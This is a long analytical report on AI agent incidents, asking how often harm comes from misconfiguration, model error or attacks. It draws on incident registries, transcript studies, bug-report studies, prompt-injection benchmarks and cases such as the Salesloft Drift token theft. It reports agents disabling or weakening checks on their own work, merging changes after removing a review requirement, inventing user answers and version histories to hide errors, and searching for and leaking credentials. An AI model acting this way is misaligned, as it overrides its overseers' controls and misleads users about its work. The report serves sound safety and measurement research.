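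The `find` error shows how much the second level can differ from the first. The second level also changes over time. In the session mode example, the same line in the same file can be dangerous under one version of Claude Code and have no effect under the next.

Surveys of live servers show that someone is running the software, but not what the system does. A demonstration server with invented customers and a server connected to a company's real customer database can return the same list of tools, and the surveys count both as servers without authentication.

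Kapner and colleagues also tried to get closer to the third level with an experimental rule to detect a component that reads a credential and is connected to another that can send data over the network. This combination let the shop's agent leak its password. The rule flagged six repositories. In five, the code only sent a key to the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the rule misclassified code that counts tokens, the units of text a model processes, as code that reads a credential.

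The customer management system that Zhou and colleagues found is one of the few cases in these studies with evidence for all three levels. The server had no login, it ran queries from strangers, and the records behind it belonged to real people. The researchers did not have the server's logs, so they could not tell whether anyone had copied the records before they reported the problem.

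## How often failures occur without an attacker, compared with attacks

Scans of settings and servers count exposures, most of which may never have harmed anyone. Comparing failures with attacks requires records of events that show whether an attacker took part. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 such records from events and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. It is the most useful source for this comparison because it labels attackers separately from realized harm, which is harm that a real party suffered rather than harm that researchers showed to be possible.

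### What the registry admits

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, which fell to 487 after they merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a retrievable source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The team excluded another 52 leads that had no retrievable source. Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but not that every detail is true.

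An event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. This rule excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data and most cases in which a user merely talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden. One record can represent a single deleted database or a malware campaign with thousands of victims, so the counts don't measure how many people were affected.

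Every record belongs to one of four classes:

- *In the wild*: an attack, or an attempted attack, that somebody observed.
- *Safety failure*: an event that no attacker triggered, called a no-adversary failure here.
- *Responsible disclosure*: a vulnerability in a released product, or a specific threat to it, that became public through a report meant to get it fixed.
- *Research demonstration*: a test in which researchers showed what could happen.

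The Replit deletion and EchoLeak show why the catalogue records harm separately from class. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm even though the customer got the data back. A paper about EchoLeak calls it a "real-world" exploit, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues label it "demonstrated".

### The answer depends on whether demonstrations count

The full catalogue extends beyond misconfigured agents to robots and other autonomous machines that do not use generative AI, and to events in which the AI system was only the target or a person acted on its output. Kumar and colleagues therefore base most of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative system itself acted. They break these down by class and level of autonomy, and the totals in the last two columns are sums across the levels.

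| Class | Full catalogue | With realized harm | Generative system acted | With realized harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| No-adversary failures | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosures | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** | **336** | **81** |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records but only five of the 184 with realized harm. In one of the five, a researcher's test code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. The share of no-adversary failures changes greatly when these two classes drop out:

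| Records counted | No-adversary share, full catalogue | No-adversary share, generative system acted |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four classes | 92 of 487 (19%) | 38 of 336 (11%) |
| Only attacks in the wild and no-adversary failures | 92 of 202 (46%) | 38 of 94 (40%) |
| Only records with realized harm | 87 of 184 (47%) | 34 of 81 (42%) |

Counting every record can make failures without an attacker look like a minor problem, but they are nearly as common as attacks when only harm is counted. Counting only harm is better for judging what has happened to people who use agents, because the number of demonstrations mainly reflects how much time researchers spend looking for vulnerabilities. Researchers presumably demonstrate mostly attacks, so the first row compares attacks that happened or could happen with failures without an attacker that mostly did happen. Demonstrations still show designers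 what could go wrong, and EchoLeak was worth fixing before anyone exploited it.

The share of failures without an attacker also depends on which systems are counted. The system itself acted in 82 of the 92 no-adversary failures, but only 38 of those 82 systems were generative. The other 44 appear to be physical machines, because the catalogue contains 44 records of such machines and both groups have 43 records with realized harm. A robot that misjudges its surroundings is not an agent in the sense of a language model that calls tools. The right-hand column therefore fits the question better, though its numbers are small. Even if the 94 events in its second row were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share without an attacker would run from 31% to 51%.

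### How publication shapes the count

The 94 events are not a random sample, because they include only what somebody published and the team found. Suppose that a share *p*ₐ of all harmful attacks reaches the registry, and a share *p*ₙ of all harmful no-adversary failures. The registry then contains 44 = *A* × *p*ₐ attacks and 34 = *N* × *p*ₙ no-adversary failures, where *A* and *N* are the actual numbers. Dividing one equation by the other gives:

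*N* / *A* = (34 / 44) × (*p*ₐ / *p*ₙ)

Nobody knows either share, and modest changes to them reverse the result:

| Attacks that reach the registry | No-adversary failures that reach it | Implied attacks | Implied no-adversary failures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 440 | 340 |
| 10% | 2% | 440 | 1,700 |
| 2% | 10% | 2,200 | 340 |

If harm without an attacker is less than 77% as likely to be recorded in the registry as harm from attacks, then it is the more common kind. The registry could be biased in either direction. Legal duties to report data breaches can bring attacks to light, whereas a company whose own agent deleted some files can often restore them and say nothing. But a careful attacker may never be noticed, while a deleted production database makes a good story, and Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane both published theirs within days.

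A few publishers also have a large influence on these percentages. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. If none of them is a failure without an attacker either, excluding them raises the share of such failures from 11% to 15%. The ten largest sources supplied 170 records, or about half. Excluding those records would raise the share with realized harm from 24% to 40%.

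The same problem affects comparisons within the registry, including those between levels of autonomy. These comparisons are relevant because broad preapprovals let an agent act with less supervision. Realized harm occurs in 8% of the records about assistants, which act only at a user's request, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Most of this difference arises because researchers have published many vulnerabilities in assistants. Only 7 of the 83 records about assistants are attacks in the wild or no-adversary failures, compared with 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Among these attacks and failures, harm occurs at similar rates, in 6 of the 7 records about assistants and 30 of the 33 about fully autonomous systems.

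More fundamentally, the registry does not record the number of opportunities for failure, such as the total number of agent sessions in a year. The 38 failures could come from a million sessions or from ten billion, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate failure rates or rank vendors.

### Why the registry cannot count misconfigurations

Separating misconfigurations from model errors requires knowing what the agent could access. The registry's field for this, `tool_access`, is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 records (80%), the sources also don't report whether a safeguard held or failed.

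These gaps affect attacks as well, since a real-world attack may have succeeded only because an agent had a credential it did not need. Based on the registry alone, the number of assembly failures among the events in which a generative system acted could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 94. Other evidence, such as Replit's later repairs, can narrow this range slightly.

The registry's OWASP labels, which include one for identity and privilege abuse, don't reliably make up for the missing field. Records within OWASP's scope have 2.1 labels each on average, and automatic rules alone assigned the labels for 175 of them. The tool misuse label covers agents that stayed within the rights they had been granted, so it doesn't show whether those rights were too broad.

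The labels also deserve some caution because one curator made or settled the initial decisions, and the second person who checked all 487 records could see the existing labels. This check can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure independent agreement, so there is no kappa to report. The curator marked 113 records as debatable on who or what had acted. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells security products for agents. They therefore have a reason to find many agent failures, but no obvious reason to favour attacks over accidents.

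### A study with a denominator

Transcripts of ordinary sessions avoid one of these problems, because they include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. One research team examined 8,600 transcripts of real work with coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from its own use. A language model looked for two behaviours:

- *Overselling*, in which the agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports.
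- *Monitor evasion*, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by disabling a test.

The judge counted a case as severe if the consequences were serious or the behaviour was blatant. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. While developing the judge's instructions, the researchers had a second model argue against each severe verdict and reviewed the disagreements themselves.

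These rates measure behaviour rather than harm, because a blatant case counts as severe even if the user catches it in time. They also depend heavily on who supplied the transcripts. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. If that user contributed only a small part of the sessions, the rate of severe monitor evasion among everyone else would be about 1%. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate would be higher if it counted only sessions that had one.

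The study did not look for attacks, so it cannot compare their frequency with that of failures without an attacker. It didn't label assembly flaws either, although some of its examples clearly contain them. In one session, a shared code repository required an approving review before any merge. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own change and then restored the requirement. The study accurately classifies this as monitor evasion, but the agent could do it only because its credential allowed it to change the repository's protection. With a narrower credential, it could still have written the change and waited for a review.

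A broken tool connection contributed to another case. The agent had to interview a user through a tool. All sixteen calls returned a message that the user had answered, but no answer. The agent invented all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user later asked why there had been no questions. The study classifies the case as overselling, and a better model should have noticed the empty replies. An error instead of a false confirmation would have given it a much clearer signal.

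Both flaws are visible in the transcripts, so someone could review the same sessions again and label the condition as well as the behaviour. However, the researchers note that a transcript alone often does not show how much a skipped test mattered.

### User reports and a vendor's count

The largest public collection of complaints about agents, rewardhacking.org, contains 3,607 reports from January 2025 to June 2026, taken from GitHub, the forums Hacker News and LessWrong, and the social network X. According to Lebedel's *AI Agent Failures Are a Permissions Problem*, a language model sorted them into fourteen categories, and nobody has independently verified the reports. A report can be in several categories, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

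| Label | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overeagerness (the agent also does things nobody asked for) | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 1,555 | 43.1% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy (the agent agrees with a false premise or tries to please) | 328 | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking (the agent satisfies a test or score but not its purpose) | 217 | 6.0% |

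The second-largest label is a catch-all, which limits what the ranking can show. In *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026), the classifier rated 40.7% of the reports as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as costly to recover from and 3.4% as severe or irreversible. The article also notes that people tend to post about dramatic failures and that nobody knows how many sessions the reports come from.

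Lebedel, who works for StackOne, a company that sells narrowly limited tool access for agents, concludes from these figures that agent failures are a permissions problem. His example is an agent that sets up accounts for new employees and also decides to close a departing employee's account. If the agent doesn't have permission to close accounts, the call fails, but the agent can still set up new ones.

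*3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* gives a different example of overeagerness, in which a coding agent asked to fix one failing test also rewrites three neighbouring files. A narrower permission is harder to define here because the agent needs to edit project files, and nobody can be sure beforehand which ones the repair will require. An approval step could make the extra changes visible, but it would also mean more prompts. Both examples would receive the same label, so the 43.4% does not show how many reports a better configuration would have prevented. The published categories also don't separate attacks from other causes, so they can't be compared with the registry's 110 attacks in the wild.

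In other collections, the selection rules largely determine how many failures with and without an attacker are included. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. A shop's agent that overpays a refund because a tool wrongly returned zero would not qualify, since it was trying to do what the shop wanted.

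A count from the data security company Cyera does compare the two kinds of event. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, began with 7,246 public records and used a language model, followed by manual review, to identify 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these (55%), they say, agents caused harm without an external attacker. This is somewhat higher than the registry's 42–47%, but it is a vendor's figure with several unexplained features:

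- Elsewhere, the report describes the 188 as cases that involved production environments, which is a different criterion.
- Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents. The total is 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344.
- The cases include robotaxis that stopped in traffic.
- It states that PocketOS permanently lost recent data, although Crane later confirmed a recovery.

Based on conversations with customers, Halamish and Tokarev add that companies rarely disclose access control failures, particularly when they can quietly reverse a change. Cyera has a commercial interest in people believing that the problem is large and hidden, but the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, public collections undercount incidents in which permissions were too broad.

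### How research filters remove setup mistakes

Studies of bug reports can undercount misconfiguration because researchers often remove setup mistakes as noise before analysing the reports. The unfiltered reports may be more informative, since developers often describe their settings when they ask for help.

Shah and colleagues started with 24,193 issues and code changes, and had 19,947 left after excluding other languages, examples and unrelated files. Two of the researchers examined 68 of these by hand and found that about a third did not concern a fault in the software. These included feature requests, problems that nobody could reproduce, and user mistakes such as an incorrect environment setup. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to remove the 6,345 items that did not look like bugs, and drew their sample from the remaining 13,602.

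The filter makes sense for a study of defects in agent software, because developers have nothing to repair if a user entered the wrong key. But it could make credential problems look rarer than they are. Five of the 361 root causes were missing or incorrect credentials, which scales to about 190 of the 13,602 items. If one in ten of the items that GPT-4.1 removed was a setup mistake, the filter discarded about 630 such mistakes, more than three times as many. Shah and colleagues do not report the real proportion, so the example only shows how large the effect could be.

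*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of coding agents, filtered out setup and tool problems at two points. It started with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks because most of their issues concerned tools and usage, including local environment errors and API problems, rather than the models. The remaining 13 projects yielded 16,586 issues, which three language models narrowed to 789 candidates. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact, leaving 547 cases. The study also excludes attacks, because it deliberately covers harm during ordinary use.

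Excluding the six frameworks increases the share of failures attributed to the models. Frameworks are the software people use to connect models to tools, and Shah and colleagues drew 234 of their 385 faults from them.

Security research, by contrast, selects for attacks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, chosen from 743 publications, and classifies each by the part of the agent where its main vulnerability lies. About 66% concern the perception layer, which takes in text and other input and is where attacks such as prompt injection begin. Only four (4.7%) concern the action layer, which includes tool misuse and sandbox escapes. Papers on attacks outnumber those on defences by 3.9 to 1.

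Hossain and colleagues consider this emphasis out of line with real-world risk. Their figures show what researchers write about but include no count of incidents to measure that risk. The search also required security terms such as "attack", "vulnerability" or "prompt injection", so it could easily have missed a paper about expired credentials or incompatible data formats. The 66% is therefore a share of security papers, not of all research on agent failures.

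The layers also partly reflect where an event starts. A paper about a malicious email that makes an agent delete files can count as perception research, even if the deletion depended on a tool with more permissions than it needed.

Tests for agents can also miss failures that occur without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, whose 1,054 test cases combine 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks. Every case contains a malicious instruction, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database after an unexpected login error.

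Security research and software research can both leave out cases where a user gives an agent the wrong credential, because there is no attack or software bug to record. The small number of misconfigurations in these datasets is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

### What data would settle the question

The comparison requires a defined set of sessions, including those without problems, and three facts about each: whether somebody attacked the agent, how the agent was configured, and whether anyone suffered harm. Suppose that a provider had this information for 100,000 sessions, with the following invented figures:

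| Configuration | Sessions | Harm without an attacker | Harm from an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permissions wider than the task | 20,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Permissions that fit the task | 80,000 | 20 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **50** | **15** |

The bottom row shows that harm occurred without an attacker in 50 sessions and through an attack in 15. The other rows show that harm without an attacker occurred in 0.15% of sessions with excess permissions and 0.025% of the others, a sixfold difference. Attacks caused harm in 0.05% and about 0.006% of these sessions, respectively, an eightfold difference. A public incident database might contain the 65 harmful events but not the 99,935 other sessions, so nobody could calculate any of these rates from it.

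Even this table would not prove that the permissions caused the difference, because people may grant wider permissions for longer and harder tasks, where more can go wrong anyway. A provider could test this by replaying harmful sessions in a copy of the environment, changing only the permissions, to see whether the harm disappears and the agent can still complete the task. Models do not respond identically every time, so each session would need several replays with both the original and the changed permissions.

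Successful attacks should also be counted as a share of attempted attacks. An agent that reads only internal files encounters fewer malicious instructions than one that reads email from strangers, so a low rate of harm from attacks could mean only that few people have tried. To calculate this share, providers would have to record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Serious failures are probably so rare that only large providers could collect enough data to measure how often they occur. Anthropic's review of its cyber tests found six affected runs among 141,006, which shows that a company can count such failures if it has the logs and knows which setting to look for. At that rate, finding 100 cases would take about 2.4 million runs, and the estimated rate would still have a margin of error of about 20% from chance alone.

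Smaller organisations could at least improve the public record with incident reports that list the agent's permission rules, each credential's rights, the tool versions and whether a person approved the action. Kumar and colleagues could then fill in the field that is now unknown in every record. Most companies will hesitate to publish details that might help an attacker or a plaintiff, but they could give those details to an independent investigator who publishes only the totals.

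## How severe the failures are, and how misconfiguration enlarges attacks

A rare failure that destroys a company's data can do more damage than a common one that wastes ten minutes. Al Hasan and Biswas scored the severity of each failure they confirmed in their study of coding agents, which covers only harm during ordinary use.

### Severity of 547 reported failures

The researchers filtered 16,586 GitHub issues down to 547 failures. They sorted these, along with problems described in 185 research papers, into 33 risk types, and one failure can belong to several. The most common types on GitHub were breaking an explicit instruction (221 failures, or 40.4%), destroying data or code (134, or 24.5%) and getting around access controls (100, or 18.3%).

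The severity scale has five points and takes account of both the damage and the work needed to repair it:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | The agent deletes more than 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that takes extensive manual work to repair | The agent invents a version history to hide its errors |
| 3, medium | Damage that goes unnoticed at first | The agent disables security code so that tests pass |
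| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | The agent restructures code without a good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | – |

The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as critical (150) or high (176). Systems stopped working properly in 411 cases, users lost data in 170, and 48 cost money directly. Security breaches occurred in 101 cases, although no attacker was involved. In one of these, an agent debugging an authorisation error searched the developer's computer for credentials and put the secrets it found into a web request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. The PocketOS agent also searched for a credential after an error, but used it to delete data.

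### A $2,400 bill for 35 megabytes of data

A developer asked Claude Code to set up a database and related services in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated several other services. Everything worked, so the developer noticed the overspending only six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. A suitable setup would have cost about $30.

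The model chose badly, but the system was also badly configured, because other settings would have limited the loss and still provided a database. The bill grew by about $400 a month, so a spending alert after the first month could have saved about $2,000. Requiring a person to approve any service above a certain monthly price could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Al Hasan and Biswas use this case as an example of critical harm. The money was gone for good, but the loss built up over six months, which fits poorly with "immediate". The scale stops at 5, so losing a company's entire production database could score no higher than this bill. The scores rank failures roughly but do not measure how much worse one is than another.

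The paper also attributes the 48 financial losses mainly to oversized cloud services. Only two failures in the data are labeled as oversized cloud services, so most of the losses must have had other causes.

### What contributed to the failures

The researchers assigned one or more contributing factors to each failure:

| Factor | Failures | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent gives the task priority over an explicit restriction | 244 | 44.6% |
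| The agent treats sensitive files like any others | 141 | 25.8% |
| The agent acts on a false picture of the system | 136 | 24.9% |
| Tool and API misconfiguration | 134 | 24.5% |
| The agent satisfies a test or other measure but not its purpose | 122 | 22.3% |
| The agent fails to retrieve the current state of the project | 105 | 19.2% |
| A safety rule blocks legitimate work | 15 | 2.7% |

The fourth factor covers agents that configure other software based on what they learned in training, without checking the actual environment. In the paper's example, an agent added a software library to a live web service without testing whether it would run there, and the service crashed. The factor does not measure how often owners set up their agents badly.

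In a sample of 15 failures, the researchers tried to separate the model's errors from those of the software around it. They attributed nine failures to the model and six to the software. With so few cases, the software's true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The sample also covered only the three most common factors. It excluded the fourth, tool misconfiguration, which the researchers link more closely to the software, so they might have attributed more failures to the software if the sample had been broader.

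### Why complaints overstate typical severity

People rarely report minor failures, such as an agent wasting two minutes, so issue trackers can make severe failures look more common than they are. In a hypothetical example, agents cause 9,000 minor failures and 1,000 severe ones, and users report 1% of the minor failures and 15% of the severe ones. The issue tracker contains 90 minor and 150 severe failures, so severe failures make up 62.5% of the reports but only 10% of all failures.

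The study's filter also raises the share of severe failures, because the reviewers removed bugs without operational impact. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent visible, severe failures. The 60% therefore describes the complaints that passed the filter. In the larger collection of 3,607 user complaints, a language model using a different scale rated only about 20% as hard to recover from or worse.

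Comparisons between tasks have the same weakness. Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the failures, and about two thirds of the failures in each were high or critical in severity. The paper concludes that the risk grows with an agent's freedom to change things. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files cannot delete them. But people also use coding agents heavily for fixing bugs, and the researchers concede that they cannot estimate the chance of failure for any task.

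The bias could also run the other way for some kinds of harm, if the failures that companies resolve privately are expensive ones.

### Stolen access to hundreds of companies

Attacks can do more damage than most accidents because an attacker can repeat a successful method against many victims. In August 2025, attackers used Salesloft's AI sales assistant, Drift, to reach the customer records of other businesses, without needing to deceive the assistant. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

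*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. They retrieved accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Larsen said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

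The same attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but the rights granted to those tokens limited the damage. Larsen and colleagues report that the attackers could reach only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift. If a company had connected three of its 5,000 mailboxes, the theft would have exposed at most three. With a token for the whole company, the same method would have exposed all 5,000.

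The Salesforce tokens evidently allowed much more. Some of that access may have been necessary, because a sales assistant has to look up customers. Whether the assistant also needed to read thousands of support cases depends on how each company used it. Google's report does not list the rights each token carried. Companies could have reduced the harm without changing those rights by keeping passwords out of their support cases.

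### 20,225 accounts and one missing check

In 2026, attackers hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's High Touch Support, an AI-assisted system that helps people who have lost access to their accounts. The attackers asked it to send password reset links for other people's accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta counted 20,225 hijacked accounts in a filing with the state of Maine.

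Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a separate part of the code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) instead describes hackers who repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, but the planned repair supports its explanation. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta will fix the address check before it relaunches the tool. A working check would prevent a reset link from going to a stranger, however persuasive the request.

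This was both an attack and an assembly failure, because the missing check let the attackers repeat the takeover thousands of times. The filing dates the incident to 17 April, and Meta found the flaw on 31 May. If the attack ran throughout those 44 days, the attackers took over about 460 accounts a day.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, limited the damage. Attackers who had reset the password of an account that used it still could not log in, because this protection did not depend on the support system.

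The number of victims is a poor measure of how much each one lost, and Meta has no evidence of what information, if any, the attackers viewed. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a higher New York Times figure of about 34,000 affected users, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised.

Both attacks are well documented because they were large, so they do not show how much damage a typical attack does. Accidents can also have many victims, such as the rental firms that relied on PocketOS. But an accident usually stops when somebody notices it, whereas an attacker has a reason to continue.

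### The same attacks under different harnesses

Controlled tests can show more directly how much an agent's setup affects attacks. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, built 128 test cases, each with a legitimate task and a malicious instruction hidden in material that the agent has to process. The cases cover six phases of an agent's operation:

| Phase | Cases | What the agent handles |
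|---|---:|---|
| Configuration | 22 | Credentials, connections and policies |
| Extension | 22 | New skills and plugins |
| Routine operation | 21 | Emails, web pages and documents |
| Stored state | 21 | Memory and saved preferences |
| Consequential actions | 21 | Payments, deletions and deployments |
| Recovery | 21 | Repairs after an incident |

The researchers tested 14 pairings of six models with three harnesses (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes) and ran each case three times per pairing. They simulated the payments, messages and other services. A language model judged whether the agent had completed its task and whether the attack had succeeded. Its verdicts on the attacks matched those of fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample of 360 runs.

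Attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, depending on the pairing. Four of the models ran on all three harnesses:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% | 52.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| **Average** | **55.2%** | **33.0%** | **42.4%** | **43.5%** |

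Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. On average, though, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, with mean attack success rates ranging from 24% to 67% across models and from 33% to 55% across harnesses.

Test settings may explain part of the difference between harnesses. OpenClaw ran with its lowest level of model reasoning, while the other settings stayed at their defaults. The harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, so Bai and colleagues describe the results as comparisons of whole systems rather than as the effect of the harness alone. *SafeClawBench*, another 2026 benchmark, also found that stronger platform protections reduce successful attacks, but unevenly. Its platforms had no such protection against malicious plugins, which succeeded every time with every model.

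#### Why configuration tasks were the weakest point

Of the six phases, configuration had the highest average attack success rate on all three harnesses. OpenClaw's next weakest points were installing extensions and taking consequential actions, while Nanobot's was storing information for later.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the user's own request hides the attack. In one case, the user asks the agent to set up a search index and summarise some policies. The supplied settings include a password in plain text and share the data with the whole workspace. An agent can complete the task by referencing the password instead of writing it out and by sharing the data more narrowly, but many agents copy the unsafe values along with the harmless ones. The action itself looks normal because the user did ask for a change to the settings.

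An attack can create a misconfiguration as well as exploit one. The unsafe setting may stay in place after the session ends and expose the system to later attacks and ordinary mistakes.

The ranking of phases is less certain than its consistency suggests, because each phase has only 21 or 22 cases and the configuration attacks may have been harder to resist. Every case contains an attack, so the success rates do not measure how often agents encounter one.

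Recognising a risk did not reliably stop an attack. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so both must have happened in at least 46.9% of runs. An agent system therefore needs a control that blocks the action as well as a warning in the agent's reply.

### Expected loss before and after a repair

The expected loss over a year combines how often something goes wrong with how much it costs. For a configuration *c*, it is:

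*E*(*c*) = Σ *λ*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ(*c*) × *L*ᵢ(*c*)

Here *i* is a kind of trigger, such as a faulty lookup or an attempted fraud, and *λ*ᵢ is the number of such triggers in a year. The chance that a trigger leads to harm is *p*ᵢ, and the average loss when it does is *L*ᵢ. Both depend on the configuration. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all kinds of trigger.

HarnessRisk estimates *p* for attacks under test conditions. Al Hasan and Biswas's severity scores relate to *L*, but they cover only reported failures and do not include amounts of money. Neither study provides *λ*, nor do the incident registry's counts.

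Suppose the shop removes the approval step, so that its support agent can refund any amount by itself. Later the shop changes the refund tool to reject any refund above €100 and send it to a member of staff, who is assumed to catch the wrong ones. All the figures below are invented:

| Trigger and configuration | Triggers per year | Chance of harm | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
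| Faulty lookup, no cap | 50 | 20% | €900 | €9,000 |
| Faulty lookup, €100 cap | 50 | 8% | €60 | €240 |
| Attempted fraud, no cap | 200 | 5% | €2,000 | €20,000 |
| Attempted fraud, €100 cap | 200 | 5% | €100 | €1,000 |

The cap lowers the total from €29,000 to €1,240. It blocks the €4,000 refund that a mix-up of cents and euros could cause on a €40 order, so fewer faulty lookups lead to harm. It does not stop smaller errors, such as refunding €40 when the customer was owed €15. The chance of successful fraud stays the same because attackers can learn to ask for €100, but each success brings them much less.

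If each year staff have to handle 300 legitimate refunds above €100, at five minutes each and €30 an hour, the cap costs €750 a year in staff time, which is clearly worthwhile in this example.

The shop could reach that conclusion without knowing how many attacks to expect, because the cap cuts the loss from fraud to one twentieth whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000. The loss falls that much only if attackers do not respond by trying more often. With 4,000 attempts a year, it would return to €20,000, so the shop should also limit the total that the agent can refund in a day.

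The shop may also want to protect first against a loss it could not survive, such as a deleted database, even if that event is so unlikely that it adds little to the expected loss.

### Attacks that the refund cap leaves untouched

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) use the term "containment controls" for measures such as narrow credentials and human approval, which limit the effects of an attack that has already succeeded. Their review, which has the same title as the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, sorts 284 attacks on agents into eight classes by how they work, including prompt injection, poisoned memory and compromised software packages. A refund cap can help against any of these classes, but only if the attacker wants a refund.

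| Attack on the shop | Why the cap does not help | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent disclose customer records | No refund takes place | A database account that can read only the order in question |
| A compromised orders package copies the database password | The package runs outside the refund tool | A fixed package version and a sandbox |
| A thief uses the refund key to contact the payment provider directly | The request bypasses the tool that applies the cap | A limit set by the payment provider |
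| A planted instruction makes the agent delete orders | The deletion uses a different permission | An account without the right to delete |

Each of these repairs would also reduce some losses that occur without an attacker. Removing an account's permission to delete orders protects them from a model's mistakes as well as from planted instructions.

Researchers know less about how much such measures reduce attacks in practice. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 links in the literature between a particular attack and a safeguard against it. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them (42%), and strong protection was uncommon.
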